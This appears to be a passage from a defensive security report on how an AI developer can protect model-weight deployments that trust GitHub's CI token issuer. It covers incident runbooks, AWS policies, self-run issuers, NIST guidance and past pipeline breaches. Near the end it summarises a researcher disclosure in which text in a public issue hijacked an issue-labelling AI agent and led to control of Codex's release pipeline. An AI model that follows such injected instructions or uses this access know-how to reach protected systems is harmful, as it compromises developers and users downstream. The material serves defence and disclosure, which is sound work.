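If the matching tool reports an exchange for one of the three weight roles and GitHub has no record of the job, the on-call engineer should be able to block those three roles without asking anyone. Blocking all 120 roles stops every normal deployment, so the company may want a senior manager to confirm this within, say, 15 minutes. Neither decision should wait until the cause is fully understood, since Microsoft needed ten days to find the cause of the Storm-0558 intrusion.

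The engineer's access to AWS has to come through the company's login service and not through GitHub.

#### Step 1: stop new exchanges

The quickest way to cover many accounts is an RCP that the company has written and tested in advance. This version, adapted from AWS's sample, denies any exchange that uses a token from GitHub's common address:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
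    {
      "Sid": "EmergencyDenyGitHubTokens",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Null": {
          "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "false"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The condition matches any token that has a GitHub subject, whatever its value. Without it, the policy would also block software in Kubernetes clusters that gets credentials through the same AWS request. A company that uses GitHub's enterprise address has to include that address's path in the condition's name.

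The engineer attaches the policy to the top of the organisation and to the organisational unit, or group of accounts, that contains the weights. A denial at either level blocks access to the weights, so the company can later remove the top-level policy to restore ordinary deployments while the weights stay blocked. According to Native, AWS allows five RCPs at each level and uses one itself. If the company has filled the other four, it can't attach an emergency policy until it removes one.

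If the organisation doesn't use RCPs, the engineer can delete GitHub from each account's list of issuers or edit the roles' trust policies. Both are slower than using an RCP across many accounts and harder to reverse accurately. Even with RCPs, any GitHub roles in the management account need one of these changes.

#### Step 2: end live sessions

The denial doesn't affect credentials that AWS has already issued. AWS can't cancel them, but it checks their permissions on every request, as AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. The company can therefore make them useless by denying all permissions to older sessions.

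AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a console option that adds the `AWSRevokeOlderSessions` policy to a role. Using it requires the `PutRolePolicy` permission for that role. The policy blocks every session started before the revocation, including those of legitimate jobs, but doesn't affect later sessions.

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy changes might take a few minutes to take effect. If the engineer attaches the RCP at 12:00 and revokes sessions at 12:02, but part of AWS hasn't applied the RCP yet, a forger could start a new session at 12:03 that the revocation wouldn't cover. The engineer should repeat the revocation once a test exchange with a genuine token fails, and again a few minutes later.

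The three weight roles come first, then the 15 production roles, then the rest. A script is the only practical way to cover 120 roles. AWS also explains how to cut off sessions with service control policies, which limit what the organisation's own users and roles can do.

The revocation has to stay in place until the old credentials expire, because they would work again if it were removed early. For roles with AWS's longest session length, that means 12 hours. AWS gives the same minimum for a similar denial used when a company disables an employee's access.

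A forger may also have used one role to assume another. Ending the first session doesn't end the second, so the engineer should search the logs for `AssumeRole` requests made with the suspicious credentials and revoke the sessions they created too.

#### Step 3: deploy by the emergency route

Running servers don't stop when GitHub loses access, but the company may need to release a security fix. It should have a second route ready that uses nothing from GitHub:

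- A recent copy of the code, the build tools and the ready-made steps that workflows normally download.
- A machine inside AWS that can build and deploy.
- A role that two named engineers can use together, through the company's login service and hardware keys.
- A signing method that the production servers will accept.

The last item is easy to miss. The servers require a Sigstore signature from a GitHub workflow, which an emergency build won't have. If they always accepted a second signer, an attacker would need to compromise only one of the two. The company should therefore keep the emergency signer disabled on the servers and allow only the two engineers to enable it.

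The engineers should deploy the code from before the suspected theft, plus the urgent fix, because the latest code on GitHub could contain an attacker's changes.

#### Step 4: review the exchanges

The company saves its logs, GitHub's job records and its daily copies of the JWKS before cleanup begins. It then lists every token exchange for the 18 sensitive roles, starting from the earliest date a theft could have happened. If GitHub can't give a date, the review should go back as far as the logs do.

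The search has to cover all AWS regions. AWS records requests to the token service's global address in US East (N. Virginia), even if a different region handled them, so searching only the company's home region could miss the forged exchange.

For each token exchange with no matching CI job, the company uses the access key ID to find every later action. It looks first for copied weight files, then for anything that would let the forger return, such as new users, access keys, roles or issuers, and changed trust policies. If the role could read stored passwords, the company replaces them.

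AWS also records how it verified the issuer's web connection, which may reveal a false JWKS. The value is `IAMTrustStore` if AWS used its own trusted certificate authorities, or `Thumbprint` if it used a stored thumbprint. GitHub's exchanges should normally show `IAMTrustStore`, so a sudden change deserves attention. However, the value would stay the same if an attacker had a fraudulent certificate from a trusted authority.

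#### Step 5: restore trust

Before the company restores access, GitHub has to confirm that it has withdrawn the stolen key and blocked the route used to steal it. The company then checks that the key is missing from the current JWKS and waits for the longest cache time it has measured at AWS. Restoring access sooner could let the forger back in.

The engineer removes the denial from one test account first, then from ordinary accounts once a deployment to the test account works. The weight roles stay blocked until the company finishes its review and adds at least one check outside the token. If GitHub can't explain how the thief got the key, as Microsoft couldn't in 2023, the company has good reason to leave those three roles disconnected.

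#### Other relying parties

The forger's tokens may also work outside AWS, so someone else should go through the rest of the inventory at the same time.

| Relying party | Stop new access | Deal with access already given |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Disable the provider in the workload identity pool | Disable the whole pool if its existing tokens must stop working, and check service-account tokens separately |
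| Azure | Delete the federated credential | Remove the identity's permissions, because existing tokens may work until they expire |
| HashiCorp Vault | Disable the login method that accepts GitHub's tokens | Vault revokes logins from that method, but the company must replace any long-lived passwords they could read |
| PyPI and npm | Remove GitHub as a trusted publisher | Look for releases that the company didn't make, withdraw them and warn customers |
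| Sigstore | Tell servers to stop accepting the GitHub workflow's identity | Accept only images whose hashes are on a list made before the theft |
| OpenAI's API | Remove the rule that accepts GitHub's tokens | Disable the service account and review its use |

The company should rehearse these steps with test accounts, since the providers differ in how quickly a change takes effect.

### Issuer outages

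An outage is a milder consequence of the same dependence. Nobody gains unauthorized access, but jobs can't get the tokens they need or can't run at all.

On 26 May 2026, an automated review system at GitHub mistakenly suspended the internal account that GitHub Actions uses to authenticate its runs. Customers had no control over this account. GitHub's *Incident with Actions and Pages* (2026) reports that no newly queued run started between 10:40 and 12:16 UTC. After GitHub restored the account, runs that had to download ready-made actions kept failing for another 40 minutes. GitHub has since exempted its service accounts from automatic suspension.

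A longer outage began on 6 August, when a routine update briefly reduced the capacity of a GitHub service that was already near its limit. The failure spread to other systems, and the incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. GitHub (2026) called it "unacceptable". Two later incidents that month also affected GitHub Actions. The three incidents lasted just over 21 hours in total, or about 2.8% of August, though many jobs still ran during them.

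Using its own runners wouldn't have protected the example company from the August outage. Some self-hosted runners stayed stuck after GitHub's main systems recovered, and GitHub had to recover them manually. GitHub also couldn't replay some events that should have started jobs. After an outage like this, the company should compare the versions on its servers with the versions it meant to deploy, since a missed job may not show up as a failed one.

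Some token faults look like an attack. During one GitHub incident, Depot, a build service that accepts GitHub's tokens, told customers that some token exchanges were failing intermittently with the message "Invalid token" and suggested rerunning the job. An engineer who saw only that message might suspect a forged token or a wrong trust policy. Before changing anything, they should check GitHub's status page and try a different repository. Loosening the trust policy wouldn't fix the outage, and the looser rule might stay in place afterwards.

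If the company must release something urgently during an outage, it can use the runbook's emergency route without blocking GitHub or revoking sessions. Doing so is also a realistic test of whether the copied code is current and the servers accept the emergency signature.

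## Running an issuer of one's own

A company that runs its own issuer can set its AWS roles to trust that issuer instead of GitHub's. AWS would then reject a token forged with GitHub's key. The forger might still get in indirectly, depending on what a job has to present to the new issuer to get a token.

### The options

| Option | Who holds the signing key | Who writes the claims | Who vouches for the job |
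|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed GitLab | The company | The company's GitLab server | The same server, which started the job |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | The company | The company's GitHub server | The same server, which started the job |
| Kubernetes cluster | The company, or a cloud provider that runs the cluster for it | The cluster | The cluster, which started the job's containers |
| SPIRE | The company | The SPIRE server, from rules the company sets | The machine that runs the job, and an agent installed on it |
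| Broker | The company | The broker, usually by copying the CI provider's claims | The CI provider |
| AWS's outbound token service | AWS | AWS, apart from any tags the caller adds | AWS, which checks the caller's AWS credentials |

#### CI software on the company's servers

With self-managed GitLab or GitHub Enterprise Server, the server that starts a job also gives the runner its bootstrap credential and signs the job's ID token. GitLab.com's and GitHub.com's keys can't sign tokens for that server. The company has to move its code to the server, but it could start with the repositories that use the three weight roles.

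GitHub Enterprise Server's default subject contains only names, but GitHub's reference describes a template that uses `repository_id` instead. Adding `context`, which supplies the branch or environment, should give a subject such as `repository_id:74:ref:refs/heads/main`. An organisation's template affects a repository only after someone opts that repository in, so it's easy to miss some repositories. Reused names are a smaller risk here than on GitHub.com, because only people with accounts on the company's server can take an old name.

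#### A Kubernetes cluster

A Kubernetes cluster signs tokens for the software it runs, so a company that runs its jobs in a cluster already has an issuer. Outside services often can't reach the cluster to fetch its public keys. The usual answer is to copy the discovery document and the JWKS to object storage, such as Amazon S3, and set the cluster's issuer address to match. The discovery document is short. Its two most important entries are the issuer's address and the location of the JWKS:

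```json
{
  "issuer": "https://oidc.example.com/build",
  "jwks_uri": "https://oidc.example.com/build/keys.json"
}
```

The full document also lists the signing methods, such as RS256, and the kinds of response and subject that the issuer supports. The `issuer` value has to match the `iss` claim exactly. Allam and Arderne point out that even a trailing slash matters, because relying parties compare the two as plain text.

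The subject in a cluster's token looks like `system:serviceaccount:builds:model-deploy`, where `builds` is a namespace and `model-deploy` is a service account in it. If someone deletes the account and creates another with the same name, the new account gets the same subject. If the cluster hosts GitHub runners, the token identifies the runner's account but not the repository whose job it is running.

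#### SPIRE and brokers

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving software an identity, and SPIRE is a free program that implements it. A SPIRE server signs the tokens, and an agent on each machine identifies the program requesting one. A broker is simpler. It accepts the CI provider's token and returns one signed by the company.

#### AWS's outbound tokens

AWS introduced outbound identity federation in November 2025. A program that already has AWS credentials requests a token, specifying the service it will use the token with. AWS signs a token with the program's role as the subject, and the other service checks it against a JWKS at an address specific to that AWS account. Tokens last from one minute to an hour, and five minutes by default. AWS didn't state in its announcement whether each account has its own signing keys, but a customer with two accounts can check by comparing their JWKS files.

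This suits software on AWS that needs access to services elsewhere, such as the example company's backup in Google Cloud. It can't replace GitHub's tokens for the 120 roles, because a GitHub job has no AWS credentials until AWS accepts its GitHub token.

It can also spread the damage from a forgery. If one of those roles has the `sts:GetWebIdentityToken` permission, a forger who gets into the role can obtain genuine AWS tokens and use them at every outside service that trusts the role. The company should give that permission only to roles that need it, and limit the audiences and lifetimes they can request. Callers can also add their own claims through request tags, as AWS's *GetWebIdentityToken* explains, so a relying party shouldn't grant access based on those tags.

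### The bootstrap problem

Suppose the example company builds a broker and changes all 120 roles to trust only the broker. The `model-deploy` job still runs on GitHub's machines:

1. The job gets an ID token from GitHub, as before.
2. It sends that token to the broker.
3. The broker checks GitHub's signature, then signs a new token with the same repository and branch.
4. The job exchanges the broker's token at AWS.

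Someone with GitHub's signing key can begin at step 2 with a forged token and receive a genuine company token that AWS accepts. All 120 roles now formally trust a private issuer, but they depend on GitHub as much as before.

Replacing the GitHub token with a password wouldn't end the company's reliance on GitHub, because the job would have to read the password from GitHub's secret store. The company would also have to guard a long-lived credential again.

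A broker can still make checks that AWS can't. Before signing a token, it can use `check_run_id` to look up the job in GitHub's records and refuse if the job isn't running. A forger would then have to imitate a running job. If the broker also gave each job only as many tokens as it normally needs, a forged request would leave the real job one token short, and the failed deployment would be a warning. Like log matching, these checks don't stop an intruder who can start jobs at GitHub.

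#### Proof from the machine

To stop depending on GitHub's key, the new issuer needs evidence from something GitHub doesn't control. A machine the company owns can supply this evidence through attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the machine and the software it has started. Many servers have a suitable chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which signs with a private key without releasing the key.

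1. When staff install the machine, they record the public half of its TPM key with the issuer.
2. Each time the machine starts, the TPM stores hashes of the software that loads.
3. The machine contacts the issuer, which replies with a new random number.
4. The TPM signs the random number together with the hashes. The number stops anyone from reusing an old answer.
5. The issuer checks the signature against the recorded key, and the hashes against a list of approved software. It then gives the machine a short-lived identity.
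6. When a job asks for a token, the agent on the machine uses the operating system's records to see which program is asking. The issuer signs a token for that program.

SPIRE also identifies the machine first and the program second. Neither step needs a token from GitHub, so GitHub's signing key would not help a forger here.

But if the machine runs GitHub's runner software, an intruder who controls GitHub's job system could still send it malicious commands, and the attestation would succeed because the machine hadn't changed. Attestation identifies the machine and its software, but doesn't prove that a job came from the `main` branch of `model-deploy`.

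For the weight roles, the company could set aside a few machines that only deploy weights. A small in-house program would fetch the code, check that reviewers had signed that exact version with their hardware keys, and run the deployment. GitHub's message would only start the program. The company should also wipe the machine after each deployment, because leftover code could request tokens during the next one.

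| What the job presents to the company's issuer | Forger with GitHub's key | Intruder who can start jobs at GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ID token | Gets in | Gets in |
| GitHub's ID token, and the issuer looks up the job | Has to imitate a running job | Gets in |
| A password from GitHub's secret store | Kept out without the password | Gets in |
| Attestation from a company machine that runs GitHub's jobs | Kept out | Gets in by sending that machine a job |
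| Attestation from a machine that runs only code signed by reviewers | Kept out | Can trigger a deployment, but can't choose the code |

The last row assumes that the company also rejects old signed versions. Otherwise an intruder could ask for one with a known flaw.

#### When the machines are in the cloud

A company that rents its machines from AWS can use AWS to prove their identity. *AWS Web Identity Token*, SPIRL's documentation for its commercial SPIFFE issuer, describes accepting AWS's outbound token as that proof. The identity the issuer assigns can include the AWS account number and tags that administrators have put on the AWS role. The company then relies on AWS's signing key, but it already relies on AWS to store the weights.

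A forger with GitHub's key could still get around this arrangement if one of the 15 production roles can start a machine with the deployment machine's role. The forger could use that production role to start their own machine, and AWS would attest to its identity too. The company therefore has to deny every role that trusts GitHub access to the machines, roles and tags that the new issuer relies on.

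#### Checking the bootstrap credential

Trigger.dev gives each attempt at a task, including retries, its own signed run token. Its issuer signs an ID token only if the task is still running and the run token belongs to the current attempt. A stolen run token therefore works only until its attempt ends.

Trigger.dev also refuses ID tokens to tasks that developers run on their own computers, because it doesn't control those machines. A company that wants tokens for local testing should give those tokens subjects that no production rule could match.

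### Keeping the signing key

An issuer can sign tokens without holding the private key. It hashes each token's header and claims and sends the hash to a hardware security module or a cloud key service such as AWS Key Management Service, which returns a signature for the issuer to attach to the token. Someone who copies the issuer's disk or memory therefore doesn't get the key. The signing load is light, since even 5,000 tokens a day would require an average of one signature about every 17 seconds.

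Permission to request signatures should be protected as carefully as the signing key, and only the issuer's own role should have it. No role that can be assumed with a GitHub token should be able to use the key, change its access rules or update the issuer's server.

The key service receives only a hash, so its log shows that it signed something but not the subject. The issuer should therefore save the claims of every token together with the request ID that the key service returns. The company can then make two comparisons:

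- A signature with no saved claims suggests that someone went around the issuer's software, or deleted its records.
- A token exchange at AWS with no matching signature suggests that the forger has a copy of the key, or has added another key to the JWKS.

GitHub's customers can't make the second comparison because they don't have GitHub's signing records. Being able to make it is one of the gains from running an issuer, as long as someone looks at the results and the issuer's administrators can't edit both logs.

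Bootstrap credentials need a different signing key from ID tokens. At Trigger.dev, the bootstrap credential is a run token, which is a JWT like the ID token. If one key signed both, a relying party that skipped a check might accept a run token as an ID token. Trigger.dev never publishes the public keys for its run tokens, so no outside service can accept one by mistake.

Backing up the ID-token signing key is rarely worth the risk. If the company loses the key, it can create a new one, publish the public half, and have its jobs request new tokens, whereas losing an encryption key can mean losing the files it encrypted. It's safer to create a spare signing key in a second module and publish its public half in advance than to keep a copy of the original key.

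### Names that nobody can take over

Trigger.dev's subjects contain the organisation's ID, which is never reused, followed by the project and the environment. They don't include the task, because Trigger.dev deploys all of an environment's tasks as one bundle. Separate subjects would wrongly imply that the tasks are isolated from each other, so the task's ID goes in an extra claim. The example company should likewise check that jobs with different subjects are actually isolated. If jobs from 50 repositories share a machine that nobody wipes between jobs, one job may be able to get tokens meant for another. The separator between the parts of a subject must also be a character that the parts can't contain, unlike the hyphen in GitHub's first version.

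The issuer's address has to last as long as any relying party trusts it. A company that moves to a new address has to update the trust settings in all 120 roles and every outside service. Trigger.dev keeps an organisation's address when the organisation changes its name, and doesn't reassign a deleted organisation's address.

The issuer's domain needs the same care. An address under the company's main domain, such as `oidc.example.com`, is safer than a domain bought for one project, because many people would notice if the main domain were about to expire. The company should turn on automatic renewal, have the registrar lock the domain against transfers, and have renewal notices sent to a team rather than one employee.

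### What NIST asks for

After attacks such as Storm-0558, NIST wrote IR 8587, guidance on protecting tokens, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September. The guidance covers issuing, checking and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). It is for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it.

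The details below come from the December 2025 public draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). The draft invited comments on how long keys and tokens should last, so a company that has to comply should take those limits from the final text.

| Subject | What the draft asks for | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Storing keys | Hardware protection for systems rated moderate or high, and a hardware security module for those rated high | A hardware module for any issuer that can give access to weights |
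| Replacing keys | At most 30 days for a cloud service's key shared by several customers, three months for a key that serves one customer, and one year for an organisation's own system | A new key at least once a year, replaced automatically |
| Scope of keys | Each key works only for the smallest reasonable group | Separate issuers for the 3 weight roles and the other 117 |
| Token lifetime | Generally no more than one hour | Short timeouts on GitLab jobs, whose tokens last as long as the timeout |
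| Publishing public keys | An encrypted web connection, with an extra signature on the list where feasible | Encryption for every relying party, and the extra signature for any that can check it |
| Retired keys | Destruction of every private copy, including backups, and a watch for old key IDs | An alarm when a token arrives with a retired key ID |
| Logs | Records of token events that resist tampering | Copies in an account that the issuer's administrators can't change |

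Separate issuers need separate addresses as well as separate keys, because AWS accepts any suitable key in an issuer's JWKS.

The draft lets a company's own issuer keep a key for longer than a shared issuer can, because fewer systems depend on it. By OpenPubkey's estimate, GitHub keeps a key nearly three times as long as the draft allows for a shared key. The GitLab.com keys that staff described as never rotated exceeded that limit by much more.

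The draft also advises relying parties to consider context, such as whether the request comes from a known device or network, rather than grant access just because a token is valid. This advice supports the checks outside the token that the example company needs for its weight roles, whichever issuer it uses.

The final version of NIST IR 8587 also covers software identities, according to *NIST IR 8587 權杖與身分聲明防護指引* (sheryl, 2026), personal study notes based on a news report. The measures listed there include short token lifetimes, narrow permissions, tying tokens to a particular endpoint, and keeping them out of logs and build files. This account is second-hand, but all of these measures are sensible for CI jobs.

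Ready-made software may not meet the guidance. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares the draft with Keycloak, a free login server that companies can run themselves. In January 2026, Keycloak still listed automatic replacement of signing keys as future work. A company using it then would have had to write its own script to replace the keys, or rely on someone remembering to replace them by hand, as Microsoft did before Storm-0558.

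### Staffing and recovery

If the signing service stops, jobs can't get new tokens. If only the JWKS is unreachable, jobs get tokens but AWS rejects them with "Couldn't retrieve verification key from your identity provider", an error that AWS's *How do I resolve OIDC IdP federation errors in IAM?* explains. An organization can host the two separately. The JWKS is a small public file that rarely changes, so simple, reliable storage is enough, while the signing service needs tight access controls.

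Somebody has to be available at any hour to withdraw a key. If every key change needs two people and each engineer is on call one week in four, the company needs eight trained engineers. They don't have to work on the issuer full time, but they do have to practise. Useful exercises include:

- Replacing the key as if someone had stolen it, and measuring how long each relying party takes to reject the old one.
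- Rebuilding the signing server from code stored outside GitHub.
- Restoring the JWKS after someone has deleted it.
- Deploying an urgent fix to production while the issuer is down.

The second exercise often exposes a circular dependency. If a GitHub job deploys the issuer, the company can't rebuild it while GitHub is unavailable, and someone who can forge GitHub's tokens may be able to replace the issuer's software.

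### How self-run issuers fail

#### A JWKS that others can change

With any self-run issuer, as with Teleport's files in S3, someone who can write to the storage that holds the JWKS can add their own public key. The hardware module doesn't protect against this because the forger signs tokens with their own private key.

Only the program that rotates keys should be able to write to the storage that holds the issuer's public keys. The storage log would show a change outside a planned rotation. The company should check the keys' thumbprints after each write as well as on a schedule, so that it catches a key added for only a few minutes.

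#### A key that someone can copy

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, shows what can happen when intruders get the signing key of an issuer that an organisation runs itself. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe how the attackers took over administrator accounts for Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software for running a login issuer. The attackers exposed its signing certificates, forged valid login statements and used them to spy on email. The forged statements got past multi-factor authentication because the services receiving them assumed the issuer had already checked the user.

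Copying a signing key may leave no trace at the issuer. Galluzzo says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect, and advises companies to destroy old keys once they go out of use. The company can check in advance whether its key could be copied. If an administrator can display the private key, or if it's in a configuration file, a database or a server backup, an intruder with the same access can take it. After a theft, the best evidence is a token exchange at AWS with no matching signature in the key service's log.

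#### A domain or storage name that lapses

If the issuer's domain expires, relying parties can't fetch the JWKS, and deployments fail with the AWS message above. If somebody else then registers the domain, they can get a valid certificate for it and publish their own keys, after which AWS will accept their tokens and reject the company's.

A retired issuer is more dangerous than one still in use because nothing breaks when its domain expires. If the company stopped using an issuer two years ago but left it registered in AWS, nobody will notice the expiry, and the domain's new owner can use any role that still trusts that address. An issuer hosted in a storage bucket carries the same risk, since another customer may be able to reuse the name of a deleted bucket. The safe order is to remove the issuer from every relying party before giving up its domain or bucket.

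#### Server software without fixes

GitLab and GitHub can repair a fault on their own websites for all customers at once, but a self-managed server stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. The same is true of faults in the tokens' claims, such as the one that gave GitLab jobs from forks the identity of the original project's `main` branch.

GitHub also ends support for each version of GitHub Enterprise Server. It stopped supporting version 3.17 on 25 August 2026 and warned that it would release no more patches, "even for critical security issues". An unsupported server still issues valid tokens, so the version number may be the only sign that support has ended. The company should compare its version with the supported versions every week and alert the team well before support ends.

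#### Suppliers of the issuer's software

On 5 December 2026, two automated accounts at HashiCorp pushed code designed to steal secrets into 12 of the company's GitHub repositories. One was the repository for Vault, which can sign tokens as well as store secrets.

*Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) uses GitHub's public run logs to trace the attack, which lasted about six hours. Both bot accounts could create branches, and pushing a new branch was enough to run a job with the repository's secrets, without anyone approving the code. The accounts deleted each branch within minutes. The logs show that secrets from four repositories reached the attacker's servers. In a fifth repository, the attacker's jobs packed release keys and the credentials for HashiCorp's signing service, Signore, into files for download.

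Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, the first public report, says that credentials were stolen from at least six repositories but that Aikido found no malicious code in a release. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), published on 7 December, more cautiously describes possible access to signing credentials and also reports no evidence so far of a compromised release. HashiCorp restricted new releases while it investigated and replaced the affected credentials.

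If the attacker has working release credentials, they could sign a malicious version of Vault that passes the usual check. A company that ran its issuer on Vault and installed that version would give the attacker access to the issuer. A hardware module would prevent the malicious version from copying the signing key, but the software could still use the module to sign false tokens. Signore has the same limit, because a signing service can keep its keys safe and still sign for whoever holds its credentials.

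HashiCorp advised customers to avoid automatic upgrades for now, which conflicts with the usual advice to install fixes quickly. A customer can stay on a version released before 5 December unless that version has a flaw attackers are already exploiting. If it has to upgrade, it should first run the new version on a test server with no access to the real signing key and watch for unexpected network connections.

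The example company should also look for the same weakness in its own repositories. If a job on any new branch of the issuer's repository can read the issuer's credentials, anyone who can push a branch can take them, even if the company carefully reviews changes to `main`.

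## Deciding whether an AI developer should leave the shared issuer

If the example company moves its most sensitive roles to a private issuer, a thief could forge tokens for those roles by stealing the company's signing key, but no longer by stealing GitHub's. The move therefore makes sense only if the company would guard a key better than GitHub does and GitHub's key is a likely way for a thief to reach the weights.

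### The case for leaving

A company can't undo the theft of its model weights the way it can replace a leaked password. RAND (2024), a study of weight security that drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, reports at least one case in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. Whoever has the files can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so even a small reduction in the chance of theft can justify a lot of work.

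RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes stealing a secret from a third party. One of its examples is the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a certificate authority. The attacker issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users, without needing a key from Google. A CI provider's customers are in a similar position to Google's users, because they can lose data through a key they never held.

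A state might decide that compromising a CI provider is worth the effort. RAND points out that state groups reuse their tools and access, so each further operation costs them much less than the first. Storm-0558 used one stolen Microsoft key against 22 organisations, and a CI provider's key would work against every customer of the shared issuer. Each use of the key risks discovery, so a careful group would save it for valuable targets, probably including an AI developer's weights.

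Customers also can't inspect how the provider guards its key. For companies that face criminal groups and insiders, RAND recommends that suppliers' security match the company's own. The example company can see GitHub's public keys, but not who can use the private ones. It could ask GitHub for an auditor's report or a contractual commitment, though both are weaker evidence than an inspection.

### The case for staying

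RAND also gives a reason to stay with the shared issuer. It advises companies at the lowest of its five security levels to use existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add weaknesses than to fix them. The advice is about security products in general and is limited to "this level of investment", so it fits a small team running its first issuer better than a company with a large security department.

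GitHub can assign more people to its issuer than the example company can, and outsiders test it too. BoostSecurity Labs found the flaw in GitHub's first immutable subjects on the day of the announcement. If the example company made the same mistake in a private issuer, it might not find out for years.

Outside scrutiny of a shared issuer works best for faults that outsiders can see, such as a badly designed subject claim. It does much less for key storage. Microsoft had a large security staff and many customers, yet its 2016 signing key stayed valid until after Storm-0558 had used it.

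Other AI developers' known practices offer little guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI publish instructions for customers who log in with CI tokens, but it isn't publicly clear how either company's own CI jobs get access to model weights.

### How attackers have breached pipelines

In most public cases, attackers used genuine tokens or secrets stolen from a compromised job, account or computer. A private issuer wouldn't have stopped them if it gave tokens to the same jobs.

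#### From one developer's computer to AWS administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives the original account of a breach that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. The breach began with Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects. It was separate from GitHub's breach in May 2026, which involved a malicious Nx Console extension.

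1. On 24 August 2025, attackers put malicious code into the Nx package.
2. An employee of the victim opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which downloaded the malicious update. The malware stole the employee's personal access token, a credential for working with GitHub repositories.
3. Two days after that theft, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub repositories and found the credentials of a service account.
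4. On the third day, the group used the service account to get AWS credentials through the company's normal trust in GitHub's issuer.
5. The AWS role it reached could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator permissions.

The whole sequence took less than 72 hours. The group then read files in S3, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed the activity three days after the first theft and quickly removed the intruders.

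A private issuer that accepted the same GitHub jobs would also have let the group in, since nobody forged a token. Google Cloud's recommendations keep the trust between the CI provider and the cloud but reduce what the role can do. Google Cloud advises against giving deployment jobs standing permission to create roles, and recommends that a second person approve such changes. It also recommends an urgent alert whenever a CI account creates an administrator role.

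Google Cloud advises letting a deployment job update existing AWS stacks, which are groups of resources that AWS builds from a template, but not create new ones. An update can still add a role to an existing stack, so the company should also block the job, and any role that AWS uses to carry out the update, from creating roles.

#### The release pipeline for OpenAI's Codex

In November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, described in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* how they had gained control over the pipeline that publishes OpenAI's Codex to npm, where developers download the package millions of times a month. They started with an AI agent that labelled issues submitted to the public Codex repository. Text in an issue could make the agent follow a stranger's instructions, and the researchers worked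 from there to the release process.

The findings, published with OpenAI's permission, describe what an attacker could have done to a future release, not a malicious version that reached users. Depi has a commercial interest because it sells a product that looks for such attack routes, but the example is useful to any AI developer that has agents in its workflows.

A different issuer wouldn't have helped here either. If an attacker controls what the real release job publishes, the job's token is genuine, so the registry accepts it. The better defence is to separate jobs that read strangers' text from jobs that release software. The two kinds of job shouldn't share credentials, and a release job shouldn't reuse files that a less trusted job could have changed.

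#### What a private issuer would have changed

Running its own systems didn't protect a cryptocurrency company from theft in 2025. Intruders got in through a developer's workstation, obtained the token of a powerful CI account from the company's own Kubernetes cluster, and eventually stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency. Google Cloud attributes the theft, with moderate confidence, to a North Korean group.

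The table sets these cases beside others from earlier sections.

| Case | What the attackers or researchers obtained | Would a private issuer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Signing keys from issuers that victims ran themselves | No, the issuers were already private |
| CircleCI, 2022 | Secrets that customers had stored with the provider | No, although tokens from any issuer would have left fewer secrets to steal |
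| Storm-0558, 2023 | A provider's signing key | Yes, if the mail service had accepted only the customer's own issuer |
| Nx victim, 2025 | A GitHub account that could use the company's AWS trust | No, if the issuer accepted the same GitHub jobs |
| Cryptocurrency company, 2025 | A CI account's token from the victim's own cluster | No |
| TanStack, 2026 | A genuine ID token from a running job | No |
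| Codex research, 2026 | Control over a release pipeline | No |
| HashiCorp, 2026 | Secrets from jobs on new branches | No |

Google Cloud's wider figures also suggest that attackers usually start elsewhere. Of the cloud incidents Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025, 21% began with stolen credentials, 17% with deceptive phone calls, and 21% with a third party that the victim trusted. The third-party examples involve access tokens stolen from suppliers' software, which is a reason to limit every supplier's access, not just GitHub's.

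None of this measures how rare key theft is, because a count of known cases will understate the attacks that only a state could carry out. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The count is more useful for deciding what to fix first than for deciding what the company can ignore.

### Which attackers make the issuer the weakest link

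RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a company at that level could probably stop. It also asked experts how feasible 38 kinds of attack would be for each group of attackers, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives RAND's scores for the four kinds of attack most relevant to a CI issuer.

| Level | Attackers | Scale of one operation | Exposed credentials | Extending access already gained | Suppliers' services and equipment | Secrets that undermine a protocol |
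|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
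| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The theft of an issuer's key belongs in the last column, which covers secrets held by other organisations. It never scores higher than the other three attacks. The scores assume an average technology company with only SL1 protections, where any attacker would find exposed passwords and excessive permissions easier to exploit than the issuer.

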